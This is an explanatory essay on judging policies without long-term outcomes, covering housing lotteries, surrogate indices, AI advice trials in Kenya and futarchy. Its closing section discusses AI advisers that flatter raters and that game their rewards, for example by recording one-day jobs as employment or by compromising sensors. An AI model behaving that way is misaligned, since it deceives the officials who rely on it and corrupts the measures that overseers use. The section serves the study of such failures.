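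### Did the researchers pick the right age group by luck?

Across all the children, the offer of an experimental voucher raised earnings by an estimated $303 a year, with a standard error of $578. The large gain appeared only after Chetty and colleagues split the children by whether they were under 13 when their families joined the experiment. Earlier researchers had already split the participants by city, race and sex. If the policy does nothing, twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a roughly 46% chance of producing at least one significant result, just as the best of a hundred unskilled fund managers can look skilled by chance.

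Chetty and colleagues answered this objection with a simulation. They reshuffled the voucher offers among families 5,000 times, so that any apparent effect was due to chance, and looked at 12 groups each time: two ages, two sexes, five cities and three racial groups. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a group with results as strong as the younger children's on all five main outcomes, which included earnings, college attendance and marriage. Moving the age cutoff to 12 or 14 gave similar results.

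They also tested whether the experimental voucher had any effect on individual earnings in any of these groups, with a less favorable result (p = 0.11). The same test for household income, which includes a spouse's earnings, gave p = 0.009. The evidence that the younger children benefited in some way is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 31% figure, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 56%.

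Their other reply is that they had a reason, before they looked at the results, to split the children by age. Chetty and Hendren had studied more than seven million families who moved within the United States, comparing children who moved to the same kind of place at different ages. Each additional year there closed about 4% of the gap between the children who moved and those already living there. Suppose children in the old neighborhood grow up to earn $20,000 and those in the new one $30,000. A child who moves at eight and stays until 18 would then gain about $4,000, and one who moves at 15 about $1,200. This predicts larger gains for younger children in the housing experiment, and Chetty and colleagues found them. Both studies first appeared in 2015, so outsiders have to trust the researchers that the reason for the split came before the result.

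The study of moving families had no lottery, so confounding is possible there too. Families that move when a child is four may differ from those that move when a child is 14. Eshaghnia (2022), in *Is Zip Code Destiny?*, found that how families sort themselves into neighborhoods changes over the life cycle. In September 2025, he and the economist James Heckman criticized the study in the *Wall Street Journal*. They objected that Chetty and Hendren assumed an extra year in a good neighborhood has the same effect at every age. The Archbridge Institute reposted their article, and Marginal Revolution's *Moving on Up* (2025) describes the dispute.

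If Heckman and Eshaghnia are right, the 4% figure may be wrong. But a randomized experiment can still fairly test a hypothesis that came from a flawed study, as long as the researchers choose the hypothesis before seeing the result. The criticism therefore weakens the estimate of each year's effect more than it weakens the finding that younger children gained.

Other researchers have found supporting evidence. Chyn (2018), in *Moved to Opportunity*, studied families forced out of public housing by demolition and concluded that the benefits for children were not limited to families who volunteer to move. However, Chetty and colleagues cite a study of a Chicago voucher lottery in which vouchers had little effect on the children of families in private housing. Families often use ordinary vouchers to rent a better home in the same neighborhood, so a voucher may help children only if the family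 moves to a different neighborhood.

### What the lottery could not settle

HUD assigned the vouchers by lottery, but it didn't randomize the ages at which children moved. Children who moved at eight spent more years in the new neighborhood than those who moved at 15. The younger children may have gained from the extra years, or the older ones may have lost out because leaving friends is harder for a teenager. Chetty and colleagues say that their data can't separate these explanations.

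The new neighborhoods also differed from the old ones in many ways at once. For example, they were safer and their residents had more education. Kaestner (2020) argues in *The Moving to Opportunity Experiment* that the results therefore don't establish that reducing a neighborhood's poverty would improve its children's future. In *Response to "The Moving to Opportunity Experiment"*, Chetty and colleagues note that he doesn't dispute the earnings gain, and they agree that the study doesn't settle what caused it. The cause matters to a mayor who wants to improve a poor neighborhood without moving anyone out of it.

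### Policies without a control group

Most policies start everywhere at once or go to whoever applies, so there is no control group against which to check an official's forecast that people will do better with the policy than without it. Waiting longer or collecting more data doesn't solve this. More data would have reduced the noise in the simple comparison between adults who moved and adults who stayed, but the estimate would have settled at a gain of about $1,650 that moving didn't cause.

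Researchers can sometimes find a substitute for a lottery, as Chyn did with the demolitions, but they then have to argue that the families who had to move were otherwise like those who didn't, which a lottery would have ensured. The manufacturer considering Brazil would find a fair comparison harder to make. It could compare itself with rivals that entered the market, but those firms may have entered because they had more money or better products, and there may be only a few of them.

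When a program has more applicants than places, a lottery is an easy way to create a control group. Good records matter just as much. Before the draw, HUD collected Social Security numbers for 90% of the participants born in or before 1991. Chetty and colleagues could use the numbers to match 99% of those people to tax records up to 18 years later, without having to find them.

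## A job-training programme judged from its first eighteen months

Raj Chetty, one of the economists who found the housing experiment's late earnings gain, has also worked on a way to estimate such gains without waiting for them. Doctors have long used surrogates, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome, such as tumour size in place of a cancer patient's survival. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025, with an earlier version from November 2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues judge a programme by combining several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. They tested the method on a job-training trial with nine years of records, so they could compare the early estimate with the actual outcome.

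The programme, Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), helped Californians on welfare find work in the 1980s. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. In Riverside, staff urged people to take any job they could find. The programme group there had 4,405 members and the control group had 1,040. Over the 36 quarters after random assignment, the Riverside programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

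The gain averaged 11.7 points over the first six quarters, but the 36-quarter average implies a gain of about 5.3 points a quarter over the remaining thirty. An official who judged the programme by its first eighteen months would have estimated its effect at nearly twice the 36-quarter average.

### How the surrogate index works

The method has three steps.

1. Take older data on people whose late outcomes are known, and fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from early measurements and from background such as past earnings.
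2. Use the formula to calculate a prediction for every person in the new trial, in both groups. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the programme group's.

If the formula simply adds up early measurements S₁, S₂ and so on with weights b₁, b₂ and so on, the estimate is

effect on the late outcome = b₁ × (effect on S₁) + b₂ × (effect on S₂) + …

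Suppose the older data show that people who worked in neither quarter 1 nor quarter 6 went on to work 15% of the nine years. Having a job in quarter 1 adds 10 points to that prediction, and having one in quarter 6 adds 40. The new trial then gives these results:

| | Programme group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work in quarter 1 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| In work in quarter 6 | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
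| Predicted share of nine years in work | 37% | 31% | 6 points |

The last difference is 0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 points. A plain average of the two early gains would give 15 points. The index gives less because many early jobs don't last, and the older data show how much to discount them.

### What six quarters predicted

For their older data, Athey and colleagues used 13,725 people from the trial in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and ignored which of them had been in the programme. The early measurements were each person's quarterly employment, earnings and welfare receipt. The table shows the estimated effects on employment in Riverside, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The measured nine-year effect is 6.4 points.

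| Quarters of data used | Average gain so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 (0.9) |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 (0.9) |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the measured effect. It also predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the measured $249, although the average gain over those first six quarters was $327. This success was partly guaranteed, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters already observed. A stricter comparison uses only the thirty later quarters, for which the index implies a gain of 5.0 points and the measured gain was 5.3.

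The estimate is also more precise than the measured effect. Its standard error is 0.6, compared with 1.2 or 1.0 for the measured effect, depending on where in the paper it is given. That is a reduction of 40–50%, although Athey and colleagues report 35% in their abstract. The index is less noisy because it leaves out the ups and downs in people's later working lives that the early measurements can't predict.

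But the standard error only covers uncertainty from sampling. After one quarter, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.7, which was precise but badly wrong. An official in 1990 could not have told this from the interval. She also could not have known that six quarters were enough, because the estimate had risen every quarter until then and levelled off only afterwards.

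She also couldn't have made the calculation at the time, because the "older" data came from other counties in the same trial, whose nine-year outcomes arrived no sooner than Riverside's. Using the method in practice would require data on people who had started at least nine years earlier, perhaps in a very different job market.

### What has to be true

Random assignment makes the comparison of early measurements fair. Estimating the programme's effect on the late outcome requires two more assumptions. Surrogacy means that the programme changes the late outcome only through the early measurements, so two people with the same background and the same early record have the same prospects whether or not they were in the programme. Comparability means that the relationship between the early measurements and the late outcome is the same in the older data and in the new trial.

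The method's data can't test either assumption, because the older data don't show who was in a programme and the new trial has no late outcomes yet. Athey and colleagues could test both because they had the full records. To test surrogacy, they checked whether being in the programme still predicted nine-year employment among people with the same early records. With one quarter of records, employment was 5.2 points higher for people in the programme. With six quarters, the difference was only 0.4 points, well within the noise.

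Comparability failed its test, because people in Riverside worked 1.1 points less over the nine years than people in the other counties with the same records for the first six quarters, and the gap was statistically significant. The index still came out close, which can happen if everyone in Riverside works 1.1 points less than predicted, because the error is then the same in both groups and disappears when one average is subtracted from the other. Errors in the weights don't cancel, so in the worked example, if a recession meant that a job in quarter 6 added 20 points instead of 40, the true effect would be 4 points but the index would still give 6.

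Surrogacy can fail even if the programme works entirely through early jobs. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives a formal example that fits job training well. Suppose U is a person's motivation, which nobody records. Early success is S = T + U, where T is 1 for people in the programme and 0 for others, and late success is Y = S + U. In older data without a programme, S equals U, so Y = 2S, and each unit of early success predicts two of late success. The programme adds one unit of early success, so the index predicts a gain of 2, but the true gain is 1. The prediction is too high because the relationship between early and late success in the older data includes the effect of motivation, which the programme doesn't change.

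Athey and colleagues also calculated how much the estimate depends on each assumption. With six quarters of data and no surrogacy assumption, the effect on employment could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. These are worst cases, but they show that the early data alone couldn't rule out harm from the programme.

### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat and killed patients

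A heart attack often leaves people with extra heartbeats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled. Howick, quoted in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, explains that these beats pump too little blood and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill. Doctors therefore had good reason to expect that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The number of extra beats was the surrogate for the outcome, death.

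The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes how the trial compared two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, with a placebo in 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, an interim analysis in 1989 found more deaths among patients on the drugs, and the researchers stopped giving them. They continued with a third drug, ethmozine, but stopped testing it in 1992 because it was also killing patients. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but also caused other, fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

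Surrogacy failed here because the drugs affected survival in a way that the count of extra heartbeats didn't capture. Suppose that having fewer extra beats would by itself prevent 3 deaths per 100 patients, while the drugs' other effects cause 8. An index based on extra beats would show 3 lives saved, when the net result is 5 lives lost. A larger trial that counted only heartbeats would have given the same wrong answer with more confidence.

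Doctors then had to decide how far the result applied. Guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to other kinds of heart disease. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that no relevant data supported this, since most of the trial's patients had recently had a heart attack and few had received the treatments to restore blood flow that are now common. Caution was reasonable after so many deaths, but it may have kept a useful drug from some patients.

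### Surrogates tested on many experiments

One job-training trial and one heart trial can't show how often surrogates work. Online companies have better evidence because they run thousands of A/B tests (randomised experiments on their users), some of them for months.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 tests at Netflix with 1,098 versions of its recommendation algorithms. They built an index from the first 14 days and compared the launch decisions it implied with the results after 63 days. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% were significant improvements at 63 days, and none was significantly worse. But Netflix would have launched only 65% of the versions that were significant improvements at 63 days.

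Zhang and colleagues also report that the two verdicts agreed about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of versions showed no significant effect at 63 days, so an analyst who always answered "no effect" would have been right that often. The 95% figure also looks slightly too high. The index found no significant effect for 86.5% of versions, so the verdicts must have differed for at least 7.5% of them. As with GAIN, the late outcome was an average that included the early days.

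Later work, mostly from 2024 to 2026, has had mixed results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020, published in a journal in 2024), Yang, Eckles and colleagues found that after the first month an index estimated the effect on 18-month revenue about as well as the real figures did. When they used revenue over the first one to six months instead of the index to choose whom to target, they did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. In *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang tested the method on nine long-running trials in poorer countries and found that it reduces noise but adds some bias.

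Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, studied 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, with 20 days of early data and outcomes on day 55. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the links were linear, the effects of a change should develop over time in the same way as the outcomes. They didn't, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00002). Hartog and colleagues propose treating each past experiment as one data point, so that the analyst can find those whose early effects resembled the new one's and see how large their effects were later. This avoids the surrogacy assumption because it uses effects that companies have already measured. It still relies on the new change being like some of the old ones, and few governments have 196 finished job-training trials to compare it with.

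Chen tested whether analysts would notice when the surrogacy assumption fails. Using public data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, Chen hid most of the purchase data at random and estimated the effect on purchases from early signs such as website visits. The estimates were off by 24.9% on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check designed to catch the problem did so in only 11% of attempts, though it worked in an experiment with 14 million users. GAIN had 5,445 people in Riverside, so passing a test of surrogacy there is weak reassurance.

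When some late outcomes have already arrived, Chen recommends using them to correct the prediction. Suppose a fifth of the customers have reached the end of the period. The real effect among them is 5 points, while the index predicts 7 for them and 6 for all customers. This fifth seems to have responded a little more strongly than customers in general, so the corrected estimate is 5 + (6 − 7) = 4. In practice the analyst multiplies the bracketed term by a factor that depends on how good the predictions are. The method is safe only if the customers whose outcomes have arrived are like the rest, which may not be true of the earliest to join. It couldn't have helped in Riverside, where nobody's nine-year outcome was known after eighteen months.

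*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-run effects rarely reverse in the long run, though they agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop experiments with very bad early results, so nobody learns how those would have ended. The experts thought that a simple early version of the final measure was often hard to improve on, but that some well-run long experiments were still necessary.

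### When the surrogate becomes the target

The reversals that Sigerson and colleagues do describe often involve content quality. For example, Facebook gave a random group of users a news feed with fewer penalties for low-quality posts, including clickbait. After a month these users were more active than other users on most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Athey and colleagues use clickbait to explain the danger of relying on one surrogate. Suppose that in older data 10% of people click on an honest advertisement and one in ten of those buys the product. An index based on clicks then predicts one purchase for every ten clicks. If 30% of people click on a misleading advertisement and one in a hundred of those buys, the index predicts 3 purchases per 100 viewers, but the real number is 0.3. The honest advertisement produces 1 purchase per 100 viewers, so a company that picks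 advertisements by this index will pick the worse one.

The index may have been accurate for every advertisement in the older data. The trouble starts when somebody, or an algorithm, searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose a company tries 1,000 changes, and each moves the early measure by r + b. The part r carries through to the long-run outcome and the part b doesn't. Both vary around zero in a bell curve, r with a standard deviation of 1 and b with a standard deviation of σ. The company launches the change with the highest early score. On average, the share of that score that is real is

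1 ÷ (1 + σ²).

| Spread of b (σ) | Winner's early score | Winner's long-run gain | Long-run gain if b also does some harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

As the company finds more ways to move the early measure without real benefit, the winning score triples while the long-run gain falls by more than two-thirds. The last column assumes that those ways also do a little harm, with each unit of b lowering the long-run outcome by 0.2, and there the winning change makes things worse. This resembles hiring the best of a hundred fund managers, whose record may be partly luck, except that luck doesn't become more misleading over time. An algorithm rewarded on clicks can get better at raising the score without real benefit, because training reinforces whatever raised the score, including tricks that were absent from the older data.

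People do the same, which one expert at the workshop called "metric gaming". For example, past experiments might show that users who are still active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so a team sends everyone a notification on day 7. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

Using several surrogates makes them harder to game, since a misleading advertisement may get clicks without getting people to spend time on the seller's website. Athey and colleagues make the same point about schools that teach to the test. But a system rewarded for both clicks and time spent can still learn to raise both, so extra measures help most against tricks that nobody has optimised yet.

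Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of surrogate indices, so that officials can look up, for instance, which early records predict the long-run effects of job training. The library would be useful, and Opportunity Insights, the research group that hosts the project, has invited others to contribute. But suppose a ministry paid job centres according to the index in the worked example, where a job in quarter 6 counts four times as much as one in quarter 1. A centre could arrange temporary jobs in quarter 6 for a fifth of its clients, choosing people who would otherwise be out of work. Its index would rise by 8 points, more than the measured effect of GAIN in Riverside, even if all those jobs ended the next month. To find out whether a higher index still meant lasting gains, the ministry would have to keep following a random sample of clients, and a control group,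 for nine years.

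## Business advice from a language model in Kenya

In 2023 business-school researchers tested an AI adviser with the same kind of trial that measured the effects of the California job programme. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

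The owners ran fast-food stalls, poultry farms, internet cafés and similar businesses. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The owners found the study through Facebook advertisements. Before the lottery, they answered three surveys about their revenue and profit.

The 322 winners could message the assistant on WhatsApp as often as they liked. It replied with three to five suggestions, and an owner could type a number to hear more about one of them. The researchers had told it about Kenyan conditions, so it would suggest family loans or a savings group to an owner looking for money, rather than venture capital. In all, 275 owners used it at least once and sent 4,810 messages.

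The other 318 owners got a business guide from the International Labour Organization. Any help might prompt an owner to think harder about the business, or to report better figures out of politeness, and the guide was meant to produce these effects without the AI. Earlier research had found that such guides rarely change anything, and only one owner in the trial mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.

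### An average near zero

Four more surveys over the next two months covered weekly and monthly revenue and profit, and 97% of owners answered all four. The appendix to the final version of Otis and colleagues' paper gives the averages in Kenyan shillings.

| After the lottery | AI assistant | Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit | 25,987 | 25,699 |
| Monthly revenue | 54,832 | 51,392 |
| Weekly profit | 6,953 | 6,976 |
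| Weekly revenue | 15,702 | 15,965 |

The researchers combined the four measures into one index and adjusted for each owner's earlier results. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. For monthly profit, that range runs from a fall of roughly 7% to a rise of roughly 17%, so the trial could easily have missed a gain that would matter to a shopkeeper. The result does make an effect of 0.4 standard deviations very unlikely. That is about the largest effect earlier experiments had found for AI help with narrow tasks such as writing.

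The *Management Science* version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the assistant made owners who had been in the weaker half before the trial do nearly 10% worse, while those in the stronger half "may have benefited" by over 15%. The loss is better supported, with a p-value of 0.02 after correction for the number of tests, compared with 0.09 for the gain.

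Otis and colleagues publicly registered this split in advance, unlike the age split in the housing experiment. They did so on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first follow-up survey. They also planned to compare men with women, and frequent ChatGPT users with everyone else, and found no clear difference in either case.

### Same advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues then looked for the reason in the messages. Strong and weak owners asked about the same number of questions on the same topics. They trained a program to guess from the questions which group an owner belonged to, and it was right 49% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always named the larger group. The assistant's suggestions to the two groups were just as similar.

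Stronger and weaker owners reported making different changes. In the weaker half, 39% of those with only the guide mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with the assistant described more unusual changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding a way to get power during blackouts. Otis and colleagues conclude that strong owners picked the suggestions that suited their business, while weak owners followed generic advice that cut their margins.

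This is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the split itself. The lottery decided who got the assistant but not who cut prices, so nobody knows whether the price cuts caused the losses. The text analysis was also exploratory and relied on what owners chose to write. Advertising costs money immediately but may bring in customers only later, so two months of surveys could have counted the cost and missed some of the benefit.

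It's also unclear what the assistant was being compared with. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, their 2026 article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, the researchers write that 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool. But the study's appendix records that 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week, including 38% of the control group. These figures can't both be right. If the appendix is correct, the trial partly compared one AI adviser with another. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the measured effect of a chatbot depends on what people would have done without it.

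### Better notes, similar patients

A larger trial in Kenya tested giving AI advice to medical staff. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check clinical officers' notes for mistakes. Clinical officers see patients on their own after a three-year diploma. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant who otherwise "would have just gone home."

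Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI tool. They followed 9,347 patients for 14 days, and experts judged which treatments had failed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction because patients were spread unevenly. One clinic, for instance, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

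Experts also read 2,000 of the patient records and found the ones written with AI help clearly better. The odds that the experts judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high for these records. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. But the two groups prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs about equally well, and officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure, so some of the improvement may have been in how the records were written. Most primary care patients also recover within two weeks whatever the notes contain, which left the tool little room to affect the outcome.

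As in the business trial, the results depended largely on how people used the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings for Agweyu and colleagues and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. The officers followed only 19.5% of the warnings fully and ignored 23%. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out that a less accurate adviser can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one, if it is right where the person tends to be wrong and persuades them in those cases.

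People may also follow advice and gain nothing. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025) ran a trial at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Of those who discussed a personal matter, such as their health, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Their well-being did not improve. The next evidence on business advice may come from a trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala, which Anderson registered in June (*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, 2026).

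### One suggestion out of 4,207

These trials measure an adviser's average effect on the people who have access to it, but not the effect of any one recommendation. In the business trial, the assistant made 4,207 different suggestions, and the result combines the effects of all the ones owners acted on. If half of these raised profits by 10% and the other half lowered them by 10%, the average effect would be zero, even though each suggestion mattered a lot to the owner who followed it.

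Testing a single suggestion would take a trial of its own. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether "offer a loyalty card" raises monthly profit by 10%. Profits in the control group had a standard deviation of 109% of their average. By the formula from the shop example, with one survey per owner, she needs

n = 2 × 1.96² × (1.09/0.10)² ≈ 900 owners in each group

for an even chance of a significant result. Data on earlier profits would reduce that number, but the assistant gave its most common suggestion, "Community Engagement", only 59 times. And the answer would still be an average over many shops. It wouldn't tell one owner in Nakuru whether a loyalty card was right for her.

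The diagnosis of Njeri's patient could be checked quickly because a specialist could examine the infant and confirm the defect. There is no quick check for a decision to cut prices.

### A project that does nothing

A consultancy's files may contain years of advice and results, but they show outcomes only for the options clients took. This makes it hard to use them in place of a trial.

Suppose an adviser gives two forecasts for every decision, the chance of success if the client adopts a project and the chance if it doesn't. Only the forecast for the option the client chooses can be scored, so the adviser can be perfectly calibrated on the scored forecasts and still be completely wrong about the project's effect.

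Take a project with no effect at all. Times are good or bad with equal chance. Managers have a feeling for the times and adopt the project in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones. The business succeeds 70% of the time in good times and 30% in bad, with or without the project. A thousand decisions would look like this on average:

| | Decisions | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good times, adopted | 400 | 280 | 70% |
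| Good times, not adopted | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Bad times, adopted | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Bad times, not adopted | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| All adopted | 500 | 310 | 62% |
| All not adopted | 500 | 190 | 38% |

An adviser who can't tell whether times are good or bad, but knows how managers behave, will forecast a 62% chance of success if the client adopts the project and 38% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are exactly right. They differ because managers adopt the project more often in good times. A client who mistakes the 24-point gap for the effect of the project will pay to adopt it every time and succeed 50% of the time, the same rate as without it.

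A proper scoring rule makes this worse. The correct answer to the client is that the chance of success is 50% with or without adoption, because that is the success rate if adoption has nothing to do with the times. An adviser who gives this answer has a worse expected Brier score (0.25) than one who says 62% and 38% (0.236). An AI system trained on these records would learn to give the misleading answer.

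The gap disappears if the adviser has the same information as the managers. It would then predict 70% for both options in good times and 30% for both in bad times. But records seldom include a manager's sense of the market, so it is safer to assign the options at random, as HUD did with its housing vouchers.

### Markets that choose policies

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using conditional forecasts to run a government. Under his system, which he named futarchy, voters and their representatives choose a measure of national welfare, and prediction markets are used to identify which policies would raise it. Each proposal has two markets. In one, traders bet on future welfare if the proposal passes, and in the other on welfare if it fails. The proposal becomes law if the first market gives the higher estimate. Bets in the market whose condition isn't met are cancelled and refunded.

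A trader in these markets is in the same position as the adviser. If officials passed the useless project mostly in good times, she would be right to pay up to 62 cents for a contract worth $1 on success with the project, but only 38 cents for one on success without it.

Hanson's markets make the decision themselves, so no manager's private feeling affects it. That removes the simplest form of the problem, but critics reply that some traders still know more than others. Suppose the present policy succeeds 60% of the time, and a new one either always works or never does. Ordinary traders think the new policy has a 58% chance of working, so they should prefer the present one. In one market out of five, however, insiders know whether the new policy works, and their trading will ensure that it passes only if it does.

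An ordinary trader's bet on the new policy counts only if the policy passes. Suppose it always passes when there are no insiders. Out of 1,000 such markets, 800 have no insiders, and the policy passes in all of them and succeeds in 464. In the markets with insiders, it passes 116 times and always succeeds. The new policy therefore succeeds in 580 of the 916 cases where it passes, or 63%. This makes the contract worth 63 cents to ordinary traders, more than the 60 cents for the present policy, so their bids get the worse policy adopted whenever there are no insiders to stop it.

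Hanson answers this kind of objection by proposing to decide a random share of cases by lot. If a government decides 5% of cases by coin toss and the rest as before, and all bets count, the gap between the two forecasts for the useless project shrinks only from 24 points to about 23. The remedy works if bets count only in the cases that the coin decided. In those cases, adoption is unrelated to conditions at the time or to what insiders know, so the useless project gets 50% in both markets and the doubtful new policy gets 58%.

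This gives a trader the right incentive even for a single decision, since she doesn't know whether the coin will decide it. But her research then pays off in only one case out of twenty, so the stakes have to be twenty times as large to reward the same effort. The government also has to accept the result of the coin toss. A ministry could do that for a training scheme with more applicants than places, but it's hard to imagine a parliament ratifying a treaty that way. If everyone expects the government to overrule the lottery, traders have no reason to ignore the usual signs.

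Checking afterwards whether the markets were accurate is slower still. A government that makes 1,000 decisions and decides 5% of them by coin toss gets 50 outcomes, about 25 on each side. If both success rates were near 50%, the gap between them would have a standard error of 14 percentage points.

### Warnings that prevent the event

Lotteries also help with forecasts that change what they predict. Suppose a hospital program correctly warns that 160 of 1,000 patients each have a 50% chance of deteriorating overnight, so that 80 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 160, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the cases, so only 20 patients deteriorate.

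In the hospital's records, the program predicted a 50% risk and only 12.5% of the patients deteriorated, so it looks badly overconfident. Predicting 12.5% for the same patients would have given a Brier score of 0.11 instead of 0.25. If the hospital retrains the program on these records, it will learn that such patients are at low risk. The warnings and treatment will then stop, and 80 patients will deteriorate instead of 20.

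A forecast can also cause the event it predicts. If a program gives a patient almost no chance of surviving and the doctors therefore withdraw treatment, the patient dies and the forecast looks accurate. A system rewarded for accuracy would gain from making more such forecasts. Similarly, a bank that reads a forecast of bankruptcy may refuse the loan that would have saved the firm.

To test whether the warnings help, the hospital could show a random half of them to doctors and hide the rest. Of the 80 patients with hidden warnings, about 40 would deteriorate, which would confirm the 50% forecast. Of the 80 whose doctors saw the warning, about 10 would. The difference of about 30 patients measures the warnings' effect, and it is also the number who would be harmed because the hospital hid their warnings. Doctors can justify that only while they don't know whether the warnings help. After that,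 every warning goes to a doctor, and nobody can tell from the hospital's records what would have happened without it.

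## Supervising an AI adviser whose advice cannot be checked in time

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to adopt a ten-year job-training policy, and an AI laboratory asks another system whether to delay releasing a new model. If the government adopts the policy in 2026, it will learn the outcome in 2036. If the laboratory delays, it will never learn what an immediate release would have done. Both have to act long before anyone can check the advice, and developers need something to train the systems on in the meantime.

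Developers could reward an adviser for how its past advice turned out, or for reasoning that a supervisor approves before anyone knows the outcome. Or they could train it on questions that resolve quickly and rely on its skill and honesty carrying over to the ten-year question.

### What makes outcomes attractive

Developers also use human ratings as a training signal, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes one result, sycophancy, in which a language model learns to say what users probably want to hear. An official who already likes the job-training policy may prefer a fluent memo in its favour to a better memo against it, but the memo's fluency won't affect the employment figures for 2036. In the Kenyan clinics, experts judged the notes written with AI help clearly better, but about the same share of treatments failed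 with or without that help.

Suppose that, on similar decisions, an honest adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time and a flattering adviser's succeed 50% of the time, and that each rater has a 70% chance of preferring the flatterer. The table shows how likely each check is to pick the honest adviser.

| Check | Chance of picking the honest adviser |
|---|---|
| One rater | 30% |
| Majority of 5 raters | 16% |
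| Majority of 25 raters | 2% |
| Outcomes of 25 decisions per adviser | 76% |
| Outcomes of 100 decisions per adviser | 92% |
| Outcomes of 400 decisions per adviser | over 99% |

Asking more raters makes the wrong choice more certain, because they all like flattery. Luck in outcomes averages out over many decisions, but a government choosing ten-year policies doesn't have 100 similar decisions per adviser.

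Judging advice by outcomes protects against flattery only if officials also decide in advance what counts as success. If they wait until 2036 to decide, a persuasive adviser can help them argue that the policy worked.

### Rewarding results

A developer who wants to reward an adviser for the results of ten-year policies can use only policies that started by 2016, before any language model could have advised on them. She would have to backtest a model that knows nothing after 2016, and the records would include results only for the options that governments chose. Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, wrote in 2022 that collecting outcomes for such tasks was somewhere between expensive and impossible.

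Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more hopeful about shorter horizons. He thinks a developer could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, about the number of questions some forecasting models were trained on.

An adviser that can also act may be able to raise its score without giving better advice, and more data wouldn't fix this. Suppose the job-training adviser writes the software that records who has found work, and its reward depends on the recorded employment rate. It could raise its reward by improving the training or by counting a one-day job as employment. Ought expects that a capable enough system will eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easier way to a high score.

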